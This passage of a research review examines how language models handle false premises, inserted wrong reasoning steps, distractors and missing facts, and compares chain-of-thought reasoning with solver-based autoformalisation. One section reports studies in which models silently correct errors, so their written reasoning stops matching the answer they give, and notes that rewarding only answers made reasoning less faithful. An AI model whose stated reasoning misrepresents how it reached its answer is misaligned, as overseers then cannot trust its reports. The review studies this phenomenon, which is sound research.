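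However, a user who doesn't know about a mistake can't ask the model to point it out. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* bases its standard of good behaviour on a user who unknowingly supplies a faulty document. A novelist, by contrast, can easily explain that a request is for fiction. The task prompts in *Knowing but Not Correcting* often mentioned a thesis or a research paper, which suggested that the request was not for fiction.

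An uncorrected error can also do much more harm than an unnecessary note. Suppose nine out of ten people who include a false premise know that it is false. A one-sentence note then annoys nine people for every one it helps, but it is still worthwhile if the uncorrected error would do more than nine times as much harm as the annoyance. That is clearly true of the amoxicillin leaflet but much less clear for a wrong date in a pub quiz. The model can put the note outside the requested text so that the user can still copy the text unchanged.

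In 5 of the 11 engineering replies that solved a corrected problem, the model disclosed the correction only in its prose, not in the structured answer that software would read. If another program will use the output, the model needs a separate field for reporting a flawed premise.

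## Errors inside a chain of reasoning steps

If one line of a proof is wrong, every later line that depends on it loses its support. The steps in a language model's chain of thought also build on earlier ones, so we might expect one wrong step to ruin the answer.

Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *Fragile Thoughts*, gave models a school problem about Mark, who has 14 buttons. One friend gives him three times as many, and he then gives half of the total to another friend. The solution is 14 × 3 = 42, then 42 + 14 = 56, then half of 56, which is 28. The researchers changed the second line to 42 + 14 = 54 and asked models to finish the solution. Three things can happen:

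- **The error carries through.** The model halves 54 and answers 27, as GPT-4o mini did.
- **The model corrects it.** It notices that 42 + 14 is 56 and answers 28.
- **The model ignores the step.** It reaches 28 by another route, for example by starting again from the question.

A proof checker would reject the wrong line regardless of the later steps. A test that counts right answers doesn't show whether a model corrected the error or ignored the step that contained it. It also doesn't measure how far off the answer is when an error carries through. That depends on the later arithmetic, which here turns a total that is 2 too low into an answer that is only 1 too low.

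### Interrupting a model's own reasoning

Von Recum and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, using nine open-weight reasoning models and 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic. They cut each model's chain of thought at five points, from 10% to 90% of its length, made one of seven changes, and let the same model continue eight times.

Two of the changes were meant to be harmless. One added a correct next step written by another model, and the other paraphrased all the reasoning so far. Two added noise, either random characters or a paragraph from Wikipedia. The other three were a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact, and the opening of a chain of thought about an unrelated topic.

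Most models still reached the right answer in most of their continuations on nearly every problem, whatever the change. Early changes did more harm than late ones, and the smallest model recovered least. In a harder test on the logic problems, the researchers inserted up to five wrong steps and let the model write one paragraph after each. QwQ-32B and EXAONE-Deep-32B, the strongest models in this test, still gave the right answer 99.1% of the time after five wrong steps. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time after one wrong step and 46% after five.

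The researchers used only problems that all nine models had already solved. The results therefore show that interference seldom stops a model from reaching an answer it can find by itself, but they do not show how errors affect models on problems near the limit of their ability. The results are also limited because most of the tests left the model's earlier correct steps in place.

Some of the steps labeled wrong may have been correct. One problem asks for a two-digit number that, with a 5 placed in front, becomes 12 less than nine times the original. The answer is 64, since 564 = 9 × 64 − 12. The paper's example of a "wrong" step sets the new number equal to 500 plus the original, and also to 12 less than nine times the original. Both equations are correct. Another language model wrote the "wrong" steps on request, and if it often wrote correct ones instead, the recovery rates are too high.

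In a further experiment, a different model continued the reasoning after the interruption. When QwQ-32B took over a chain begun by the smallest model, it gave mostly right answers on 97% of problems. When the smallest model took over from QwQ-32B, the figure was only 67%, about the same as with its own chains. The ability of the model that finished the reasoning therefore mattered much more than which model had started it.

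### Doubt, paraphrase and extra text

Recovery often began with a phrase such as "Wait, no". Von Recum and colleagues used a classifier to count sentences that expressed doubt about the preceding reasoning. These made up about 15% of sentences in undisturbed chains. The share rose sharply after an interruption and returned to normal within about five sentences.

Chains that ended in a right answer contained slightly more expressions of doubt, but this doesn't prove that doubt caused the recovery. Adding the word "Wait" after the interruption is a better test. When the interruption introduced an unrelated topic early in the reasoning, adding "Wait" raised the share of problems for which most answers were right by 20.5 percentage points. After a wrong step, it raised the share by less than one point, but most models already recovered from wrong steps, so there was little room for improvement.

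Paraphrasing caused the most consistent loss of accuracy, even though it was meant to preserve the content. It also halved the share of sentences expressing doubt, to about 7%, and the models continued in the same confident style. The researchers conclude that paraphrasing removes self-checking along with the hesitant wording.

That explanation is plausible, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the paraphrase replaced all the reasoning so far, while the other changes affected only the latest step. GPT-5.1 judged 92–98% of sampled paraphrases equivalent to the originals, depending on the subject, so a few had lost or changed something. Still, unlike a solver, these models did not always give the same result for equivalent sets of premises.

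Recovery usually required extra text, which takes time and money to generate. After a wrong step, QwQ-32B wrote 16% more than in its original chain and the smallest model wrote 32% more. After the irrelevant Wikipedia paragraph, they wrote 167% and 665% more, respectively. Phi-4-reasoning-plus wrote about five times as much after almost any change, including the insertion of a correct step, so repairing errors can't account for all of its extra text.

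### Errors in a solution the model is asked to finish

Aravindan and Kejriwal found that errors did much more damage. They altered the first few steps of a worked solution and asked 13 models to complete it, using 100 school mathematics problems for each of five kinds of alteration. The table shows the percentage of right answers for seven of the models when the researchers changed the result of one equation.

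| Model | Correct steps supplied | One wrong equation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ministral 3B | 80 | 22 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 95 | 39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 61 |
| GPT-4o mini | 98 | 73 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99 | 92 |
| Qwen3 235B | 99 | 96 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98 | 99 |

Gemma 3 4B lost 56 percentage points and GPT-5.2 lost 7. With 100 problems, each point is one problem, so the small differences among the strongest models mean little. But the difference between small and large models is much too big to be chance.

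The other alterations did less harm. Irrelevant extra sentences lowered accuracy by 0.4 points on average, and missing steps by about 2. A false equation attributed to the problem's author lowered it by about 3 points, compared with 18 for an ordinary wrong equation. The drop was probably smaller because the researchers left the correct equation next to the false one, so the model could still use the right value. Changing the unit lowered accuracy by about 9 points, but many questions didn't specify a unit, so some answers marked wrong may have been right in another unit.

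Three factors probably explain why a wrong step did so much more damage here than in the study by von Recum and colleagues. All the models in that study had been trained to reason at length, but many of the weakest models here had not. The solutions here were only 3 to 10 steps long, which left fewer chances to return to an earlier point. The next step also usually needed the altered number.

The request matters too, because a model asked to complete a solution may reasonably treat the supplied part as given, much as models in other experiments accepted false premises in a user's request. Some of the larger models didn't treat it as given. In another problem, Gemini 3 Flash told the user that the partial solution contained a typo and recalculated the value. Mistral Large said it would "correct any mistakes" and recalculated the value, but didn't say which number was wrong.

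### Repair, or steps that did not matter

A model that gives the right answer after a wrong step may have corrected the error, or the answer may not have depended on that step. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tried to distinguish these cases. They took problems that a model had solved in several steps, altered one step of its solution, deleted everything after it, and had the model continue from there. A second language model then sorted the continuations into the three outcomes. The table gives the results for Google's Gemma 2 9B.

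| Problems | Solved without interference | Error carried through | Openly corrected | Ignored |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% | 1.6% | 94.5% |
| Exam questions in many subjects | 74.8% | 22.3% | 36.3% | 41.5% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% | 21.7% | 37.4% |

On the easy problems, the written steps hardly affected the answer, so Gemma's high score there is weak evidence that it can repair errors. Similarly, Ana's prohibition still held after her allergy record went missing. On harder problems, the model relied more on its written steps, so errors in them did more harm.

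The problem sets also contained different kinds of error, which might explain part of this pattern. Jia and Mu therefore put wrong numbers into a set of hard arithmetic problems. In these problems, 64.5% of the errors carried through, compared with 3.9% for wrong numbers in school mathematics. The size of the error made almost no difference. A number off by one carried through about as often as one that was more than doubled.

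The split between corrected and ignored errors is much less reliable. When the researchers changed the instructions to the model that sorted the results, the share of non-carried errors it labelled as ignored ranged from 4% to 89%. Human reviewers found fewer open corrections than the original labels showed. On the hard reasoning problems, they also found in a random sample that 24% of errors carried through, against 44% by the original labels. The reviewers' figures were lower for the exam questions (15%) and school mathematics (0%), so difficulty matters, but the increase is less steep than in the table.

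Jia and Mu tested Llama 3.1 8B on the same collection of school mathematics problems as *Fragile Thoughts*, so the results can be compared directly. The model lost about 12% of its right answers when Jia and Mu altered its own solution, and about 36% when Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied a faulty one. Part of the difference may arise because Jia and Mu kept only problems that Llama had solved alone. The difference also suggests that a model is more likely to follow an error in a solution it has been told to finish.

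Training a model to reason reduced the damage. In a small DeepSeek model trained this way, only 3–17% of errors carried through, depending on the problem set. Jia and Mu tested no model with more than 9 billion parameters, so the figures for today's largest models could be very different.

### Recovery that the written reasoning doesn't show

Sometimes a reasoning model follows a wrong step to a wrong conclusion in its chain of thought, and then gives the user the right answer. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, found that this was common when they put an arithmetic error at the start of the reasoning. In one case they inserted the line 3 + 4 = 6. The model's reasoning reached an answer of $20, but its final answer was the correct $18.

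Three models derived from DeepSeek-R1 corrected the error only in their final answer on 55–78% of school mathematics problems, and corrected it explicitly in their reasoning on less than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected it in its reasoning on 43% of problems and only in its final answer on 20%.

The pattern also appeared on newly written problems, so memorised answers to well-known problems do not fully explain it. It persisted when the researchers hid the question while the model wrote its final answer, so the model wasn't just solving the original question again. The model could still have recalculated the answer from the numbers in its reasoning, which is also a kind of repair.

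To look for the source of this behaviour, Phan and colleagues calculated the average difference in the models' internal states between runs that had recovered from faulty reasoning and ordinary runs that had also ended in a right answer. The words most closely associated with this difference included "Wait", "but" and "Nope". Adding the difference to Qwen3-4B's internal states raised its accuracy after an inserted error from 77% to nearly 90%, and subtracting it lowered accuracy to just above 50%. This is good evidence that the difference has a causal effect on recovery. However, adding it sometimes led a model to reject correct steps.

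Jia and Mu had much less success with a similar method in Gemma 2 9B. Adding a single direction to the model's internal states didn't reliably change any outcome. A stronger version with eight directions changed the outcome in 14 of 57 cases where an error had carried through. Gemma may lack the mechanism that Phan and colleagues found, since it has no special reasoning training, or the method may have missed it.

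**Errors that models make themselves** are much harder for them to fix than inserted ones. In ordinary runs, Phan and colleagues found almost no cases of wrong reasoning with a right final answer. The highest share was 1.9% of school mathematics problems, for the smallest R1 model. These cases were rare partly because the reasoning was seldom wrong. When it was wrong, each of the four models still reached the right answer on 5% to 11% of problems, far below the rate for inserted errors.

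The main reason is probably that researchers insert errors into problems the model can usually solve, whereas a model's own errors tend to occur where its knowledge is weak. Similarly, Kawada and Kellis found that models shown false values most readily accepted the errors they were already inclined to make. A model can easily fix a slip in a familiar problem, but if the error comes from a misunderstanding, the same misunderstanding is likely to affect the model's check.

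Whether a model corrects an error may also depend on who appears to have made it. *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) describes earlier findings that models reliably fix errors attributed to someone else, but not the same errors in their own output. Adding "Wait" reduced this gap by 89.3%, which suggests the models often had the knowledge to correct the errors but didn't use it.

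When a model recovers from an error without saying so, its answer improves but its written reasoning becomes a poor guide to that answer. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) inserted flawed reasoning into the work of 12 open-weight models on 7,186 problems from seven kinds of task. They counted a result as faithful if it met two conditions: the flaw changed the model's conclusion at some point, and the reasoning either agreed with the answer or the model explained why they differed. About half the results failed this test. But a model that openly rejects the flaw and returns to its original conclusion also fails, because the flaw has not changed its conclusion. The overall failure rate is therefore a poor measure of how often models hide a problem.

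Silent corrections were especially common in mathematics and programming, where a wrong step usually leads to a plainly wrong answer. Adding reinforcement learning, which mostly rewards right answers, lowered the share of faithful results from 60% to 46% in one family of models and from 61% to 51% in another. Rewarding only the answer does little to train a model to report the errors it has overcome.

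### Faulty worked examples

Before developers trained models to reason at length, users often showed them how to reason by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. *Can Language Models Perform Robust Reasoning in Chain-of-thought Prompting with Noisy Rationales?* (Zhou, Tao and colleagues, 2024) tested what happens when those examples contain bad steps. Each prompt had three examples, all with correct questions and final answers.

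One task was addition in base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. The researchers inserted either true but irrelevant statements, such as a list of the oceans, or wrong calculations, such as 5 + 9 = 14, which treats the numbers as base 10. The table gives GPT-3.5's accuracy.

| Inserted steps in each example | Irrelevant steps | Wrong steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.4% | 46.4% |
| 2 of 10 | 39.3% | 23.2% |
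| 4 of 12 | 30.3% | 10.1% |
| 6 of 14 | 26.6% | 6.0% |

When two steps in ten were wrong in the examples, the model's accuracy halved, although the wrong steps didn't change the examples' answers and weren't premises of the new question. The model was using the examples to learn an unfamiliar procedure, so it learned the mistakes too. On questions about family relationships, where it already knew what words such as "aunt" mean, the highest level of wrong steps lowered accuracy only from 46% to 28%.

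Taking the most common of several answers from the model raised accuracy to 61.5% with clean examples, but accuracy was only 7.5% when the examples contained the most wrong steps. The model was given the same faulty examples for every attempt, so the attempts shared the same errors. A method that let the model compare each faulty example with a single clean one worked better, improving accuracy by an average of 17.8% across the tasks. GPT-3.5 is now very old, and a current model would need no examples for base 9. The risk is probably greater when an organisation uses examples to teach a model an in-house procedure.

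### Must errors compound?

A well-known argument, which *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) attributes partly to the AI researcher Yann LeCun, holds that language models are bound to fail at long tasks. It takes the earlier calculation for an answer that needs many facts and applies it to every word or piece of a word. If each piece has a 1% chance of being wrong, a text of 100 pieces is entirely correct only 37% of the time, and longer texts are correct even less often.

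The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion follows only if errors are independent, equally likely at every step, and never repaired later. Some theoretical work assumes the last condition. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026), for example, assumes that adding more text never brings a faulty output closer to the correct one. The models that wrote "Wait, no" and then solved the problem don't satisfy that assumption.

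Repair helps a great deal, but by itself it doesn't remove the exponential decline. Suppose each step goes wrong with probability e, and the model repairs each error with probability r. The chance that no error survives n steps is

(1 − e(1 − r))ⁿ.

If each step has a 1% chance of error (e = 0.01) and nine out of ten errors are repaired (r = 0.9), the chance of a correct result after 100 steps is about 90%, compared with 37% without repair. After 1,000 steps it is 37% again. Repair at this rate allows a chain ten times as long for the same chance of success, but that chance still falls exponentially with the number of steps.

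*Beyond Exponential Decay* argues instead that only a few key tokens determine whether a text succeeds. If 10 tokens in a 100-token text each have a 1% chance of error, and the other 90 each have a 0.01% chance, the whole text is correct about 90% of the time. The chance of a fully correct text still falls exponentially, but mainly with the number of key tokens, which may grow much more slowly than the text.

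The test with repeated wrong steps provides a rough check of whether the steps affect the answer independently. If each wrong step had the same independent chance of ruining an answer, accuracy after five wrong steps would be the fifth power of accuracy after one. The last column gives that prediction.

| Model in the study by von Recum and colleagues | After one wrong step | After five | Predicted after five |
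| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QwQ-32B | 99.8% | 99.1% | 99.0% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 98.4% | 93.4% | 92.3% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 95.0% | 88.1% | 77.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 63.4% | 45.6% | 10.2% |

The prediction is close for the two strongest models, which had little accuracy to lose, but it greatly overestimates the loss for the others. This is probably because problems differ in how fragile their answers are. The first wrong step ruins the most fragile answers, and those that survive it tend to survive the next four as well. Some of the loss after the first wrong step may also come from failures that would have happened without it.

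### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In long tasks, errors can also depend on one another in a harmful way. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, started from the same formula but used it to ask how long a task a model can finish. If each step succeeds with probability p, the longest task it can complete without error with probability s is about

H = ln s / ln p.

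A model with 99% accuracy per step has an even chance of completing about 69 steps without an error, compared with about 690 steps at 99.9% accuracy. A gain that looks tiny on a short test therefore makes a large difference on long tasks.

The researchers gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words. In each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Nearly all the models were almost perfect on the first turn when they answered without writing out their reasoning. But even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. A constant accuracy would have to be at most about 95.5% per turn to produce that result, so the model must have become less accurate as the task went on.

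A model's accuracy could fall during a long conversation because of the conversation's length or because of the model's own earlier mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these causes by rewriting the model's earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, the largest models were nearly perfect even at turn 100. Their accuracy fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. The scoring checked each addition against the model's previous total, so a model wasn't penalised again for an inherited error. The earlier mistakes made new addition errors more likely.

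Sinha and colleagues call a model's tendency to make more mistakes after seeing its own earlier ones self-conditioning. A model learns in training to continue a text in keeping with what came before, and the most natural continuation of a text full of mistakes is another mistake. Larger models were no less affected.

*When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) offers a simple formula for such an effect. If q is the error rate when all earlier steps are right, and c measures how strongly earlier errors raise it, the error rate at step t is roughly

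q(1 + c)ᵗ⁻¹.

With q = 1% and c = 0.05, the rate rises from 1% at the first step to 2.5% at step 20 and 11% at step 50. The formula is only an illustration, because nobody has fitted it to data and it assumes that an error's influence never fades.

Self-conditioning can't cause the first mistake, however, because the model's context contains no mistakes until then. It therefore doesn't reduce the share of error-free runs. Instead, it turns runs with one mistake into runs with many, which matters most in tasks where a single mistake would have been tolerable or easy to fix.

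Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models didn't refer back to their earlier answers while reasoning. For models that can't reason before answering, deleting the old answers from the context also helped, while asking them to check their work helped only partly.

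Reasoning also made much longer tasks possible. When the researchers supplied all the words at once, GPT-5 could add the numbers for 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy. Claude Sonnet 4 could do so for 432 words and Gemini 2.5 Pro for 120. By the formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one uncorrected error in 10,000 steps, whereas an ordinary adding program would have made no errors. All three models date from 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them.

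An error in a running total is also unusually hard to notice and correct, because nothing later in the task reveals it. But a model that writes software can run the program, see it fail and fix the fault. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring gives no credit for such corrections, so their figures can't be applied directly to work where mistakes are easy to detect and undo.

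## Formal and informal reasoning tested on the same altered problems

In autoformalisation, a language model translates a problem from ordinary text into logic, and a solver works out the answer. The solver makes no mistakes in its inferences, but it works only on formulas. The same model can also answer the question in words, although it can go wrong at any step of its reasoning. Researchers can therefore alter a problem and compare the two methods directly. Three studies have done this, and their results seem to conflict on which method tolerates errors better.

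### From text to formulas

Suppose a user supplies the clinic's rule and Ana's record and asks whether she may have amoxicillin. Autoformalisation takes five steps:

1. The language model chooses a symbol for each property, such as Allergic(x) for "x is allergic to penicillin".
2. It writes each sentence as a formula. The rule becomes ∀x (Allergic(x) → ¬MayReceive(x)), meaning that no allergic patient may receive the drug. Ana's record becomes Allergic(ana).
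3. It writes the question as a formula, MayReceive(ana).
4. A parser checks that the formulas are well formed and passes them to the solver.
5. The solver tries to prove the question's formula and its negation. Here it proves the negation, so the answer is no.

The language model can make mistakes in the first three steps. If it leaves out a bracket, the parser rejects the formula and the user sees an error message. If it writes Allergic(x) in the rule but PenicillinAllergy(ana) in the record, the solver treats these as unrelated properties and reports that the answer is unknown. If it drops the "¬" from the rule, the solver proves that Ana may have amoxicillin. As with misformalised theorems, the solver can't detect the mistake because it has nothing to compare the formulas with.

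In *A Closer Look at Tool-based Logical Reasoning with LLMs*, Lam, Thatikonda and Shareghi (2024) give examples of small mistakes that stop a solver. One, in puzzles about invented creatures, is writing "Jompuses" for "Jompus", which any reader would overlook. When they reran an earlier system, the share of translations that executed fell from 99% to 20% because GPT-3.5 kept leaving a bracket incomplete.

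They also compared three solvers on ProofWriter, a set of logic questions in simple English. The table shows the results for GPT-4o's translations when the possible answers were true, false and unknown. The last column is the difference between the other two.

| Solver | Translations that ran | Right answers | Wrong answers without an error message |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Z3 | 75.0% | 74.2% | 0.8% |
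| Prover9 | 97.3% | 95.7% | 1.7% |
| Pyke | 99.8% | 79.2% | 20.7% |

Pyke was more accurate than Z3, but about a fifth of its answers were failures with no error message. Nearly all of Z3's failures produced an error message, which would usually be much safer in a clinic.

### Distractors and inserted negations

Hoppe and colleagues started from 520 yes-or-no questions, each testing one of nine basic rules of inference. Seven models from 2024 answered them in words, with and without a chain of thought, and also translated them for a theorem prover. The researchers placed up to four distractors before each problem, of three kinds:

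- Encyclopedic sentences came from Wikipedia, such as one about a place 21 km from Karimnagar.
- Logical sentences resembled the problem itself, such as "All dresses are clothes".
- Tautologies were statements such as "True is not false".

Informal reasoning averaged 73–74% with or without distractors. The solver method scored about the same without distractors but lost 4 to 11 points when they were added, with the smallest loss for encyclopedic sentences.

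This loss came from the translation step, not the prover. Classical logic is monotonic, so adding "all dresses are clothes" to the premises never undoes a proof about something else. Without distractors, 98% of GPT-4o mini's translations could be parsed, but with logical distractors only 74% could. The models seem to have left the encyclopedic sentences out of their translations, but to have written extra formulas for the logical ones because those looked like premises. Tautologies caused trouble because the models used symbols for "true" and "false" that the notation didn't define.

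The scoring hides what happened next. When a translation couldn't be parsed, the program guessed true or false at random. GPT-4o mini's solver method was right on 80% of the questions it could parse, so guessing on the rest gives

0.74 × 0.80 + 0.26 × 0.50 = 0.72,

close to the 73% that Hoppe and colleagues report. Without the guesses, the method gave about 59% right answers, 15% wrong answers and 26% error messages. Informal reasoning gave about 80% right answers and 20% wrong ones, with no error messages. So the solver method was less accurate but also had slightly fewer silent failures, until the guessing added more. Hoppe and colleagues suggest using informal reasoning as a backup when parsing fails. If it did as well on those questions as on the others, the combined accuracy would be about 80%.

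Most of the weaker models' answers were guesses. Gemma 2 9B wrote usable formulas for 41% of the original questions and 4% of those with logical distractors, so its 52% accuracy on the latter came almost entirely from random guessing. Sending error messages back to the models produced more formulas that parsed, but no consistent gain in accuracy. Many of the repaired formulas probably had the wrong meaning, in which case the repair only hid the error.

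The other alteration was a counterfactual premise, which the reasoner must accept as true for the problem even though it contradicts common knowledge. Hoppe and colleagues inserted a single negation, as in "all men are immortal", which reversed the right answer. Both methods lost 12 to 13 points on average.

A prover does not use outside knowledge, such as whether men are mortal, and the formulas parsed about as often as before. Hoppe and colleagues therefore suggest that the models translated the negation wrongly. In support of this, GPT-4o mini lost 20 points when it wrote its formulas in one notation but only 12 in another, although both can express the same content.

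However, the size of the loss is doubtful because the two sets of questions had different proportions of "no" answers. "No" was correct for 65% of the original questions (340 of 520) but only half of the 160 counterfactual ones, so a program that always answered "no" would score 15 points lower on the counterfactual set. The solver method is also biased toward "no", because if the translation drops a link in the reasoning, the prover finds no proof, which counts as a "no".

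### Longer chains of inference

Wang, Seggoju and Paschke (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models*, found more evidence in favour of solvers. On three established sets of logic problems, four strong models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, scored at least 96% with either chain-of-thought reasoning or a solver, and the average difference between the two methods was below one point. For earlier systems built on GPT-4 and GPT-4o, researchers had reported gains of 12 to 26 points from using a solver on one of these sets, though most of the systems also used retries or voting.

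The methods differed more on harder problems that the researchers generated for the study.

| Inference steps needed | Chain of thought | With a solver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| 3–5 | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| 6–9 | 78.7% | 84.0% |
| 10–13 | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| 14–17 | 59.3% | 73.7% |

From the easiest to the hardest level, the solver method kept 76.7% of its accuracy and chain of thought kept 62.2%. The solver is as reliable at step 17 as at step 1, so its losses must again come from translation. At the hardest level, the solver method was right on 98% of the questions whose answer was "undetermined", but on only about 57% of those with a definite answer. We would expect this if one bad formula broke the chain and left the solver unable to prove anything. A wrong "undetermined" is usually less harmful than a wrong "yes".

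The evidence on distractors is weaker. Wang and colleagues added them to problems that needed 6 to 9 steps. Copies of the problem's facts about other people had no clear effect on either method. Extra rules and facts that led to irrelevant conclusions lowered scores more. Between the lowest and highest amounts, chain of thought fell from 83.0% to 77.0% and the solver method from 86.7% to 83.7%, or 18 and 9 fewer right answers out of 300. Both methods also scored lower on the main set of 6-to-9-step problems than on most of the sets with these distractors, so differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

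The way the problems were made may also bias the comparison. The researchers generated them from formulas, which makes them easier to turn back into formulas, so they call the solver's advantage an upper bound. But they also discarded problems on which a language model, answering from the text, disagreed with the solver, which should favour informal reasoning.

A model that reasons well may still be poor at translating problems for a solver. On ProofWriter, the small model GPT-5-nano scored 98.8% when it reasoned in words and 45.0% when it used a solver. The smaller DeepSeek-R1 models failed completely at translation because they kept trying to solve the problems instead.

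### Implausible nouns

*Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems* (Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann, 2025) also tests "counterfactual" problems, but uses the term differently. Its 81 altered problems replace the main nouns with implausible ones and leave the right answer unchanged. In a formula, a noun is only a label, so replacing "dog" with "teapot" throughout makes no difference to a solver.

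Each model produced ten answers or ten translations per problem, and the program took the majority verdict, ignoring translations that failed.

| Model | Chain of thought, original → altered | With a solver, original → altered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral 7B | 87.7% → 61.7% | 60.5% → 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% → 72.8% | 60.5% → 55.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7% → 86.4% | 66.7% → 66.7% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6% → 90.1% | 69.1% → 66.7% |
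| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9% → 90.1% | 70.4% → 74.1% |

The solver method's accuracy never fell by more than 5 points, while chain of thought's fell by 26 points with Mistral 7B and almost 20 with Llama 3.1 8B. But chain of thought was still more accurate with every model, even on the altered problems, so a user who wanted right answers would choose it despite its larger drops.

The solver method had low accuracy because the models often translated badly. A model might write Dog(x) in one formula and CuteDog(x) in another. Without a formula stating that a cute dog is a dog, the solver can't connect the two, so it reports that the answer is uncertain. Bansal and colleagues tried having the models reason about each sentence before translating it. On a larger set of 204 ordinary problems, this improved the solver method's accuracy for all five models, though it was still less accurate than chain of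 thought.

### Why the three studies disagree

In all three studies, using a solver removes inference errors but adds translation errors. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many inferences a problem needs and how well the model translates.

Suppose a model translates an 18-sentence problem for a solver, with a 1% chance of mistranslating each sentence, and any mistranslation spoils the answer. It then succeeds 83% of the time, however long the proof. If the same model instead reasons in words and goes wrong on 3% of steps, it succeeds 91% of the time on a 3-step problem but only 63% on a 15-step one. The two methods are about equally accurate at six steps. These rates are invented, but they show why Hoppe and colleagues, whose questions each tested one basic rule, could find little benefit from a solver while Wang and colleagues found a large benefit.

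The effect also depends on the kind of alteration. The distractors in the study by Wang and colleagues had the same form as the rest of the problem, so a model that could translate the problem could usually translate them too. Some of the distractors used by Hoppe and colleagues needed symbols that the notation lacked. Bansal and colleagues changed the nouns, which makes a sentence less plausible but no harder to translate.

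Some of the damage from distractors also seems avoidable. If a parser rejects one formula, the program could discard it and run the solver on the rest. By monotonicity, removing premises can't add conclusions. Discarding an unparsable distractor would do no harm, and discarding a needed premise would leave the question undetermined. This works only if the program reports a missing proof as "unknown" rather than "no".

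### Irrelevant numbers in arithmetic

*GSM-Symbolic* (2024) made models' mistakes on problems with distractors a prominent argument against language models. It turned school mathematics problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, and one version added a clause that didn't affect the answer. For example, a girl picks 40 apples on Monday and 30 on Tuesday, and five of Tuesday's apples are smaller than average. She has 70 apples, but a model might subtract the five.

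Bansal and colleagues report that changing only the numbers lowered accuracy by about 4%. *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility* (2026) recounts that adding the irrelevant clause lowered it by up to 65%. The accuracy of GPT-4o, the strongest model in the original test, fell from 94.9% to 63.0%, according to *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic*.

The original researchers concluded that the models were matching patterns rather than reasoning. That fairly describes subtracting the five small apples. But school problems seldom contain irrelevant numbers, so the habit of using every number usually gives the right answer. Having a model turn the problem into an equation wouldn't remove the risk, because the model would decide whether to subtract five when writing the equation, before any calculation.

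More recent tests suggest that training models to reason reduces the damage but doesn't eliminate it. *DAGGER* (2026) added distractors to arithmetic problems in Bengali. With ordinary chain-of-thought prompting, the accuracy of the small model Qwen 2.5 3B fell from 53.7% to 13.0% on one set. Models trained to reason lost 14 to 20 points and wrote about five times as much text as standard models. The most harmful distractors gave quantities for people or things related to the main person or thing in the problem.

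A distractor's similarity to the problem seems to matter a great deal. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025), models read irrelevant remarks on subjects such as cognitive biases, then counted a few objects, such as an apple and an orange. They were almost always right, however long they reasoned. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) used distractors closer to the question, such as the probability that a cat weighs 325 grams in a problem about a cat and a dog. A small Qwen3 reasoning model gave much more attention to the distractor when it answered wrongly than when it answered correctly. This is only a correlation, but it is consistent with the distractor influencing the wrong answers.

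Irrelevant sentences did almost no harm in the partial solutions that Aravindan and Kejriwal supplied. But those solutions already contained correct steps, which probably made the irrelevant sentences easier to ignore.

### Missing facts

Removing a premise usually lowers accuracy more than adding an irrelevant one. *Symbolic-Neural Soft-Logic Reasoning* (2026) tested both changes on the same problems and found that irrelevant conditions had a small effect, while removing or changing one or two key premises lowered every method's accuracy much more. The accuracy of the paper's own method, which combines strict rules with a softer logic, fell more gradually than that of the others, but its advantage shrank when two premises were removed or changed.

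A solver also needs premises that no writer would think to include. Lam and colleagues give the example "People like Mark love barbecue", followed by a question about whether Mark is human. A reader can answer at once, but a solver can't unless it is given the premise that Mark is human. In *A Balanced Neuro-Symbolic Approach for Commonsense Abductive Logic* (2026), a language model supplies the unstated premises, and feedback from the solver guides the search for them. Because these premises draw on the model's prior knowledge, they may be false.

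Researchers have studied missing facts more systematically with knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between things, such as "amoxicillin – belongs to – penicillins". Answering a question often requires following several links in a row. In 2024 Xu and colleagues introduced Generate-on-Graph, a method in which a language model supplies missing links, and tested it on graphs that lacked some of the links needed to answer the questions. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses the same kind of incomplete graph, with 20% or 40% of the needed links deleted at random.

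If a question needs two links and each has a 20% chance of deletion, both remain 64% of the time. This falls to 36% when the chance of deletion is 40%. When either link is missing, a program that can only follow existing links cannot answer the question unless the graph contains another route to the answer.

A language model can fill some of the gaps from memory, but it may also invent a link. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* therefore measures separately whether a restored link matches the deleted one and whether a source passage supports it. A model might correctly remember that amoxicillin is a penicillin without having any document to cite, so checking the sources would not distinguish this link from a false one.

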